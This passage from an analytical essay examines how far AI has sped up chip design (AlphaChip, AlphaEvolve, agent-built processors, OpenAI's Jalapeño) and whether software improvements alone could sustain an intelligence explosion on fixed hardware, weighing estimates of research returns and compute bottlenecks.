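Congestion is how crowded the wires are, density is how crowded the components are, and a and b set how much each counts. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many sequences of moves and gradually favours those that score well. Mirhoseini and colleagues trained their program on many chip blocks so that it could place a new block quickly instead of starting from nothing.

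The work became famous in June 2021, when the team published a revised version in *Nature*. They claimed that the program could produce layouts in less than six hours that matched or beat human engineers' layouts in power use, speed and area. They compared its layouts with those of Google's engineers and of RePlAce, an academic placement program, on blocks of Google's TPU chips. Outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison because the TPU designs were secret.

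*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's program on public designs. It compared the program with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout. Simulated annealing keeps every improvement and accepts a change that worsens the layout's score by Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T). T gradually falls, so fewer bad changes are accepted over time. In the first version of the study, simulated annealing and the commercial tool usually did better than Google's program.

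Igor Markov, a specialist in chip-design algorithms, combined these results with an earlier evaluation by Google researchers. He concluded that AlphaChip was worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software, and slower than the commercial software.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and their Google colleague Jeff Dean replied in 2024 that Cheng's team had not run the method properly. They said the team had skipped the training on earlier blocks, used a twentieth as many machines to gather experience, and stopped training too soon. They also objected that the test designs were for old manufacturing processes, and that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* attached a warning to the paper in 2023, then removed it a year later after an investigation and published an addendum by the authors.

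The critics have since answered some of these complaints. The updated study tests Google's newer public release, both with and without earlier training, on designs for 7-nanometre processes. It measures the layouts' power, speed and area after a commercial tool has routed the wires, which is a better test than AlphaChip's own score. Cheng and colleagues still list claims about the method's scalability and its training on earlier blocks among those not yet confirmed.

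Nobody doubts that Google used AlphaChip, and Ricursive Intelligence (2026), a company that Goldie and Mirhoseini founded, says AlphaChip contributed to four generations of TPU. The remaining dispute is fairly narrow and concerns whether its layouts are better than those other methods would have produced. Google's use of AlphaChip doesn't settle this, because a layout can be good enough to manufacture even if another method would have done as well or better. Settling it would require comparing the methods on leading chip designs with equal computing power, but the companies that own such designs rarely release them.

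If Google's figures are right, AlphaChip saves designers' time and improves the chip a little. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that AlphaChip's layouts used about 3% less wire than the engineers' in one version of the TPU, and about 6% less two versions later. If we generously assume that the 6% applied to every wire on the chip and that wires used half the chip's energy, the chip would use 3% less energy. AI chips have recently been improving by about that much every month.

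### AlphaEvolve's circuit

Google next applied language models to chip design. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the models then modify the best versions. AlphaEvolve rewrote the Verilog for a matrix multiplication circuit, removing some unnecessary bits from a design that engineers had already heavily optimized. Google checked that the new version still gave correct answers, then put it into a forthcoming TPU. The announcement gives no figure for the area or energy saved.

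AlphaEvolve's efficiency figures are all for software. It found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made an important routine in Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That saving is a measured contribution to making the next AI, but it required no new chip. The circuit is part of the chip technology loop, and its effect on later models is unknown.

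A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for optimizing the next TPUs. Dean described the new circuit as a case of "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies". In two days, the system had also found better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small, fast memory), a job that had previously taken people months.

That description seems fair, because AlphaChip had laid out parts of several TPUs, Google said it trained Gemini 2.0 entirely on TPUs, and AlphaEvolve used Gemini. But Google has not reported how much worse Gemini would have been if trained on chips with the engineers' layouts, or whether a slightly weaker Gemini would have found the circuit that AlphaEvolve found. Given savings of a few per cent, the difference was probably tiny.

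### Agents that design a whole processor

Other researchers have asked language models to design an entire chip. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that an AI agent took 12 hours to turn a 219-word list of requirements into the layout of a complete processor. The agent wrote the Verilog and the tests, fixed the bugs and adjusted the circuits until signals arrived on time at 1.48 GHz. On a standard benchmark, the design scores about as well as an Intel Celeron from 2011. The team believes no AI agent had done this before. The chip has not yet been manufactured.

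In 2023, Chinese researchers used AI to generate a processor in about five hours, a task they estimated would take people 5,000 hours. SlashGear's *World's First AI-Designed CPU Paves Way For 'Self-Evolving Machines'* put the processor's performance at the level of Intel's i486SX, which dates from 1991. AI-designed processors went from matching a 1991 chip to matching a 2011 chip in under three years. That is impressive, though the comparison makes the AI look better at design than it is, because a simple design runs faster on a modern manufacturing process.

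The agent's processor is also very small. Its layout measures 70 by 70 micrometres, while the two main dies of NVIDIA's Rubin together have about 330,000 times that area. *CHIA* (2026), which presents software for research on AI-driven hardware design, cites a later paper by the team behind this processor, about an agent that built an AI accelerator in 80 hours. An accelerator matters more to the loop than a general-purpose processor, since it could run the next agent. But to count as a gain, it would have to beat the chips AI developers can already buy.

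Language models still have trouble with physical design. *PDAGENT-BENCH* (June 2026) tested 11 leading models on 353 tasks and found a substantial gap between their understanding of the concepts and their results with design tools. Newer models may well have narrowed that gap.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

The best evidence about a leading chip comes from Jalapeño, which OpenAI developed with Broadcom for inference (running trained models). OpenAI (2026) said in June that the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, and that the company's own models had sped up parts of the work. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware program, says in Tom's Hardware's *‘This is how AI should be used’* that this usually takes 18 months to two years.

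The nine months are counted from the first circuit code, and other accounts count from an earlier point. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) dates the start of design work to mid-2024, and Jon Peddie Research puts tape-out roughly 16 months after the start. Infobae's *OpenAI revela cómo diseñó el chip Jalapeño* (2026) reports just under 20 months from an architecture to the first chip.

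It's also unclear when the models started to help. Infobae reports that the engineers began with o3, a model from the spring of 2025. Richard Ho told Tom's Hardware that "that work" started in November 2025. But ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a set of live notes from OpenAI's conference talk, puts tape-out in late 2025. If the November start and the tape-out date were both right, AI would have had only a few weeks to affect the design, so one of them is probably imprecise.

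AI doesn't account for all the time saved. Broadcom did most of the physical design, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company gets custom chips out faster than others by reusing its existing circuits. The team also avoided difficult features such as three-dimensional stacking. Xataka's *Diseñar un chip de IA suele llevar años* reports that AI was far more useful for writing the circuit code than for the later physical stages, which depended heavily on Broadcom and human engineers. This is partly because the team used XLS, which lets engineers describe hardware in something close to ordinary software code, and language models handle that well. The team used the standard commercial programs for sign-off.

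Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke in October 2025 of "massive area reductions" in chip components that people had already optimized. At the conference ten months later, OpenAI said that AI had made the matrix-multiplication units 10% smaller than a human-optimized version. ServeTheHome also noted a 56% gain on one kind of multiplication, but it's unclear from its wording what had improved by that much. If the matrix units take up a third of the chip, which is only a guess, making them 10% smaller frees about 3% of the total area, which is again worth roughly a month of ordinary progress.

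OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) claims that the chip as a whole does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300, based on the chips' rated power. Shan and colleagues ran their own benchmark in OpenAI's laboratories, so OpenAI's report is not the only evidence for the claim.

Still, Jalapeño is about as efficient as the historical trend of 40% growth a year would predict. At that rate, efficiency would roughly double in the two years between the first GB200 systems and Jalapeño's planned deployment, and rise about 1.7-fold in the year and a half after the first GB300s. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño is 1.9 times as efficient as the GB200 and 1.5 to 1.7 times as efficient as the GB300. AI's share of the gain could be small, because the chip also benefits from newer memory, specialization and TSMC's 3-nanometre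 process (identified in TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*). At its rated power, the chip performs about 1.9 × 10¹³ four-bit operations per joule, still some 250 times below the estimated limit for silicon.

A revised version of Jalapeño delivers up to 25% more performance per watt than the first, according to Tom's Hardware. This gain is much larger than the 10% saving on one kind of unit, but it may only mean that the first version had flaws. Nobody outside the project can tell whether people or models introduced any such flaws, or which of the two fixed them.

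OpenAI's Jalapeño chip can't have contributed much yet to the next generation of AI. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't design it for training new models, so the company still depends on NVIDIA and others for that. An inference chip could help indirectly by running the AI systems that do research or design the next chip. But OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño only at the end of 2026, and by then the chip's successor was already approaching tape-out, so OpenAI's engineers designed most of the second generation with models that ran on other companies' hardware.

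Richard Ho doubts that his team will repeat such fast cycles back to back. He says the underlying technologies won't be ready and that it isn't worth replacing a fleet of chips with one that is only 2% better. AI may be able to halve the design time, but there is little point in finishing a design before a better process or faster memory is available. In the terms of Ord's theorem, the generations could get shorter while each one adds less.

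### Companies that want to close the loop

Ricursive Intelligence was founded to make AI and the chips it runs on improve each other. In January 2026, it raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* pointed out that the company had no commercial chip or public benchmarks at the time.

By October its founders described a system that optimizes a whole chip at once instead of dividing it into dozens of blocks. In Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026), Goldie says that if a design took a week, companies could, for example, make custom chips for space or virtual reality. For a leading AI chip, a one-week design would help less than it sounds, because manufacturing and testing can take another six months.

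Goldie also expects demand for computing to grow at least 10,000-fold in five years, and wants more efficient chips to meet much of it. If silicon has only a 200-fold gain left, the remaining 50-fold increase would have to come from more chips, better software or a replacement for silicon.

In November, the company released Ripple-65B, a general-purpose version of the model it uses for chip design. DonanımHaber's *Google'ın eski çip mimarları, sıfırdan çip tasarlayabilen yapay zekâ geliştirdi* reports a score of 80.52 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, ahead of several much larger American models. That benchmark measures software work, so a strong score makes it more believable that the model can write circuit code, but it is not evidence of how good its chips are.

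### Lithography and materials

AI has done much less for the manufacturing process, where the longest delays are. Its clearest use there is in computational lithography. Light spreads out as it passes through the mask that carries a circuit pattern, so engineers calculate a distorted pattern that will print the shape they want. Google DeepMind says Substrate, a chip-manufacturing start-up, used AlphaEvolve to make its lithography software several times faster, which allowed the company to run much larger simulations. NVIDIA said in 2024 that TSMC was starting to use NVIDIA's software to run such calculations on GPUs, and that generative AI had doubled the software's speed.

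This helps with the slow part of the loop, and TSMC's own factories made the GPUs involved. It saves calculation time, but having a mask sooner doesn't make the printed details any smaller. Larger simulations might let engineers skip some test wafers, but neither company's claim includes a figure for that.

The evidence on materials is weaker still. Schrödinger, which makes software for simulating molecules, used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms run about four times faster, and the company names materials development as one application. Faster screening of candidate materials could eventually lead to a better insulator or a replacement for silicon, but no leading chip is publicly known to contain a material that AI discovered.

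### Whether each gain enlarges the next

For the hardware loop to close, AI has to improve a chip, developers have to use that chip to make or run the next AI, that AI has to be better at designing chips as a result, and the next chip has to improve by more, or arrive sooner, than it otherwise would. Google has done the first two, but there are no published measurements of the last two.

The growth model used earlier gives a rough idea of how much AI would have to contribute. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, each doubling of chip performance makes the next one 1.15 times as hard. Let s be the share of chip research that AI does, and suppose that the number of human researchers stays the same. When chips double in performance, the AI share of the work doubles too, so total research rises from 1 to 1 + s. The next doubling therefore comes sooner only if s is above about 15%:

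| AI's share of chip research at the start | Length of the second doubling, compared with the first | Length of the fourth doubling, compared with the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% longer | 42% longer |
| 10% | 4% longer | 11% shorter |
| 30% | 12% shorter | 51% shorter |

Even a 10% share for AI would eventually accelerate progress, because AI's contribution keeps doubling while the human contribution doesn't. The table covers only thinking, and a fixed stock of equipment would slow progress in every row.

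Nobody has published a figure for s. If AI alone had halved Jalapeño's design time, it would have been doing about half the design work, well above the threshold, but Broadcom's reused circuits and the simpler architecture explain some of the time saved. Designing a chip is also only part of chip research, so AI's share across the whole industry, including the development of new manufacturing processes, must be far lower.

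A high share wouldn't prove that better chips had caused it, either. During the Jalapeño project, OpenAI's engineers moved from o3 to precursors of GPT-6 Astra, and Richard Ho said the models had "improved enormously" by tape-out. Jalapeño didn't contribute to that improvement, which can be explained by better training methods and more chips from other companies. If OpenAI's third chip takes only six months to design, that will show that AI has become better at designing chips, but it could have improved using NVIDIA's hardware.

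AlphaChip's wire savings, which grew from about 3% to 6%, come closest to a gain that increased from one generation to the next. Google's explanation is that the program improves as it trains on more chip blocks. That kind of learning would continue without newer computers, and the savings are limited because every layout needs some wire.

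## Whether better software can continue progress on limited hardware

AI systems can also become more capable on existing chips, because more efficient software lets a data centre run more AI researchers on the same hardware. In a *software intelligence explosion*, these improvements keep AI progress accelerating while the amount of hardware stays fixed.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg gave an early version of the idea in a 2010 conference paper on a "software-limited singularity." They argued that if chips become cheap and plentiful before anyone works out how to write a human-level AI, the first such program would have plenty of hardware to run on, so its owners could quickly make many copies or run it very fast. Slow progress in software would then make the eventual change more sudden. This argument depends on how much hardware exists at the start. Researchers have more recently asked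 whether software could keep improving after that with no new hardware.

### Returns to software research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, imagine AI systems that can do every task in AI research. Training a system takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so a company could reuse its training chips to run many copies. They estimate hundreds of thousands of copies for the systems of early 2025, and millions within a few years. The first systems able to do all AI research might be slow, though. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

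Eth and Davidson guess that the extra labour might cut the time software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two. They then imagine an AI that writes one research paper a month and needs two papers to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, it lasts three months, and if the one after takes 18, it lasts four and a half, so progress slows until it all but stops. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, it lasts six weeks, and if each later doubling also takes three-quarters as long as the one before, the whole series adds up to eight months.

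They use r for the returns to software research, and count all the research ever done, not just the current effort. As with chips, progress accelerates if r is above 1. Most of their estimates come from Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (probably between 0.8 and 2.4) |
| Learning from less data in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
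| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these to current AI. The last figure is the weakest because it is just the median algorithm's improvement of 28% a year divided by the 7% growth in American programmers and computer science graduates. Eth and Davidson think r might double if they include improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps double again if they include new abilities that efficiency figures don't capture. Their best guess is between 1 and 4.

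Davidson and Houlden (2025) are more cautious in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* Their central value is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, so they take seriously the possibility that progress will fizzle out.

### The estimate of 12 orders of magnitude

Forethought estimates that software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOMs, compared with about 6 for chip technology. The calculation compares how much computation an AI and a person need in order to learn:

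1. A brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes about 10²⁴ operations.
2. Forethought assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ operations, on the guess that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4.
3. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, GPT-6 would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. Matching the brain would therefore gain 5 OOMs.
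4. Software could also do better than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, so better data would help. Evolution searched blindly for the brain's algorithms and had to work within biological constraints, so better algorithms probably exist. Davidson and Houlden put these gains at another 4 to 10 OOMs.

The total is 9 to 15 OOMs, with a midpoint of 12.

The fourth step is the least certain. One of its authors explained in a comment on Davidson and Houlden's paper that he had asked various people to guess how far efficiency could improve beyond the brain, then had others review their guesses. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that the range should be much wider. The first step is also uncertain, because a hundredfold error in the brain's speed would change the total by two orders of magnitude.

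The assumption about GPT-6 already looks doubtful. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. There is little public data on how much computation developers have used to train models since 2024, but Eth and Davidson put the largest training runs of early 2025 at close to 10²⁶ operations. If training runs kept growing at the historical rate of four to five times a year, the largest would have reached only about 10²⁷ when Astra was released. A human-level system trained with that much computation would be 3 OOMs less efficient than a person, which lowers the total to between 7 and 13. Forethought's figure could still be right if the first system able to do all AI research comes later and takes a much larger training run.

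A saving in training compute also doesn't allow a proportional increase in the number of AI researchers. Suppose engineers make a model ten times smaller without making it worse. By the usual rule for training language models, it also needs only a tenth as much data, so training takes a hundredth as much compute, while running it takes a tenth as much. If all the gains were like this, improving training efficiency by 12 orders of magnitude would allow a million times as many copies, not a trillion.

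That still leaves a lot of room for improvement. If ability grows with effective compute the way playing strength does in chess, a hundredfold increase in ability requires about 3.3 more orders of magnitude of it. The remaining gains from silicon are smaller than that, but even the low estimate for software gains is larger.

Whether anyone could use the room for software improvement depends on r. Eth and Davidson assume, for illustration, that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r stays constant, each later doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings.

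| r | Time for a 32-fold gain | Time for 12 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10 months | 34,000 years |
| 0.9 | 6 months | 21 years |
| 1 | 5 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 4 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 2.4 months | 2.7 months |

At an r of 0.7, it makes no practical difference whether the ceiling is 9 or 15 orders of magnitude away. But the first 32-fold gain comes within a year in every row of the table, so an intelligence explosion that slows down could still produce a lot of progress first.

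### Limits on a fixed machine

A fixed machine can hold only a finite number of different programs. An H100's 80 gigabytes of memory can be in about 2^(6.4 × 10¹¹) different states, a number with almost 200 billion digits. One of the possible programs must be the best at AI research, and improving on it would require more hardware. But we can't tell from this count how good that program is.

Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall to zero as software approaches this limit, but they see no reason why the limit should be only slightly above the level of the first systems that can do AI research. They argue that people are probably just the first animals on Earth clever enough to do science, not the cleverest possible. This argument resembles Chalmers's argument from coincidence and has the same weakness.

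Time is a more immediate problem. Signals take time to cross the hardware, and training a new system can take months. If training always took three months, software could never produce the shrinking generation times that infinite growth requires. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient training could also be faster. That is true, but a developer who halves the computation needed must choose between training the same model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.

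### Experiments that need chips

The most serious objection is that AI research needs experiments, because researchers usually have to train a model with an idea to find out whether it works. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The estimates of r come from a period when researchers' computing power grew every year, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips.

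Eth and Davidson suggest several ways to keep making progress on limited hardware. Better software reduces the computation that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers might catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. They could also concentrate on methods that need little computation, such as better prompts.

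The first two replies weaken as models grow. Eth and Davidson concede that if the best system were the size of a "GPT-12", experiments on something like GPT-3 might reveal little about it. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that this problem already exists. In the main stage of training, efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements seem to help mainly at large scale, where experiments are expensive.

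Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much software improves as research effort grows. If research staff grow 2.5-fold a year and chips 3.3-fold, and staff account for a third of the cost of research, total research effort grows about threefold a year. Estimates of software progress range from threefold to tenfold a year, so each doubling of research effort has brought between 1 and 2.1 doublings of software.

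In a software explosion, the number of chips stays fixed and only the amount of thinking increases. If thinking counts for a third of research effort, the returns fall to between 0.3 and 0.7. Those figures already include the benefit of experiments needing less compute, because that was happening during the years measured. Eth and Davidson could answer that better software also produces more capable researchers. If that doubled the returns, they would lie between 0.7 and 1.4, and we couldn't tell from the calculation whether progress would accelerate or slow down.

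The argument also assumes that more thinking can always make up for some missing experiments, at a constant rate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to test that assumption with data from leading AI companies. Researchers and computing power could replace each other fairly easily in one version of their model, but not in another that accounted for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the nine-author Cunningham paper, which describes these findings as inconclusive.

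If thinking can replace experiments, a company that automated its research would keep speeding up even after it stopped adding chips. If it can't, progress would jump and then slow to whatever pace the chips allowed. Companies are still buying chips as fast as they can, so nobody has observed either outcome. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning teams different amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice of both. If twice the researchers helped almost as much as twice of both, experiments would not be much of a bottleneck.

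The parts of a software system that AI can't improve also limit the gain from improving the rest, which is why AlphaEvolve's much faster routine barely shortened Gemini's training. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, which could produce spurts of progress that stop when the remaining work is harder to automate.

### The evidence in late 2026

AI speeds up some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model put the figure at about four times. By the second quarter of 2026, engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. These figures don't measure research progress directly, since people can misjudge their own productivity and more code isn't necessarily better code.

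In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues used such reports to estimate whether AI could sustain an acceleration without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that each point had raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared.

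Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If returns to research are about 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so those 4.5 points have to roughly double productivity to reach the threshold. If each point raises productivity by 15%, they nearly do, but at 9% a point they raise it only about 1.5-fold. On these figures, an explosion that relied on software alone would not sustain itself.

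This estimate could easily be too high or too low. It relies on engineers' self-reports, and a faster engineer may still have to wait for an experiment. But Cunningham and colleagues find that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's authors, called the calibration "very loose". It listed several possible bottlenecks but found no overwhelming evidence for any of them. Epoch AI also found it quite plausible that AI systems would improve very quickly once they had automated all AI research.

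Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress due to AI. Its engineers could still be four times as productive, because if thinking counts for a third of research effort, four times as much thinking raises the total only about 1.6-fold. The result is consistent with experiments being a bottleneck, but also with engineers having overestimated how much AI helped them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI is already accelerating the company's work, but that no system can yet design its own successor without people.

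The speed of progress is a poor guide to whether the feedback loop is strong enough to amplify itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the loop with the rate at which research gets harder, much as Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear pile. In the paper's model, a loop can start to amplify itself before progress visibly accelerates. Progress can also be fast without such a loop, for example because companies are buying more chips.

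Faster AI research might not lead to faster progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities needed to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. If the broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, AI could become superhuman at optimizing its own code and still be unable to run a chip factory.

If the estimate of 9% is right, today's feedback loop would die out on fixed hardware even if physics placed no limit on chips. Progress could accelerate if the figure rises above 15%, without any chip getting closer to a physical limit. The software version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on each generation overcoming hardware limits, at least while software can still be improved. If experiments turn out to be the bottleneck, a company could relieve it by buying more chips of the kind it already has, which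 would take money, electricity and factory capacity but not a replacement for silicon.
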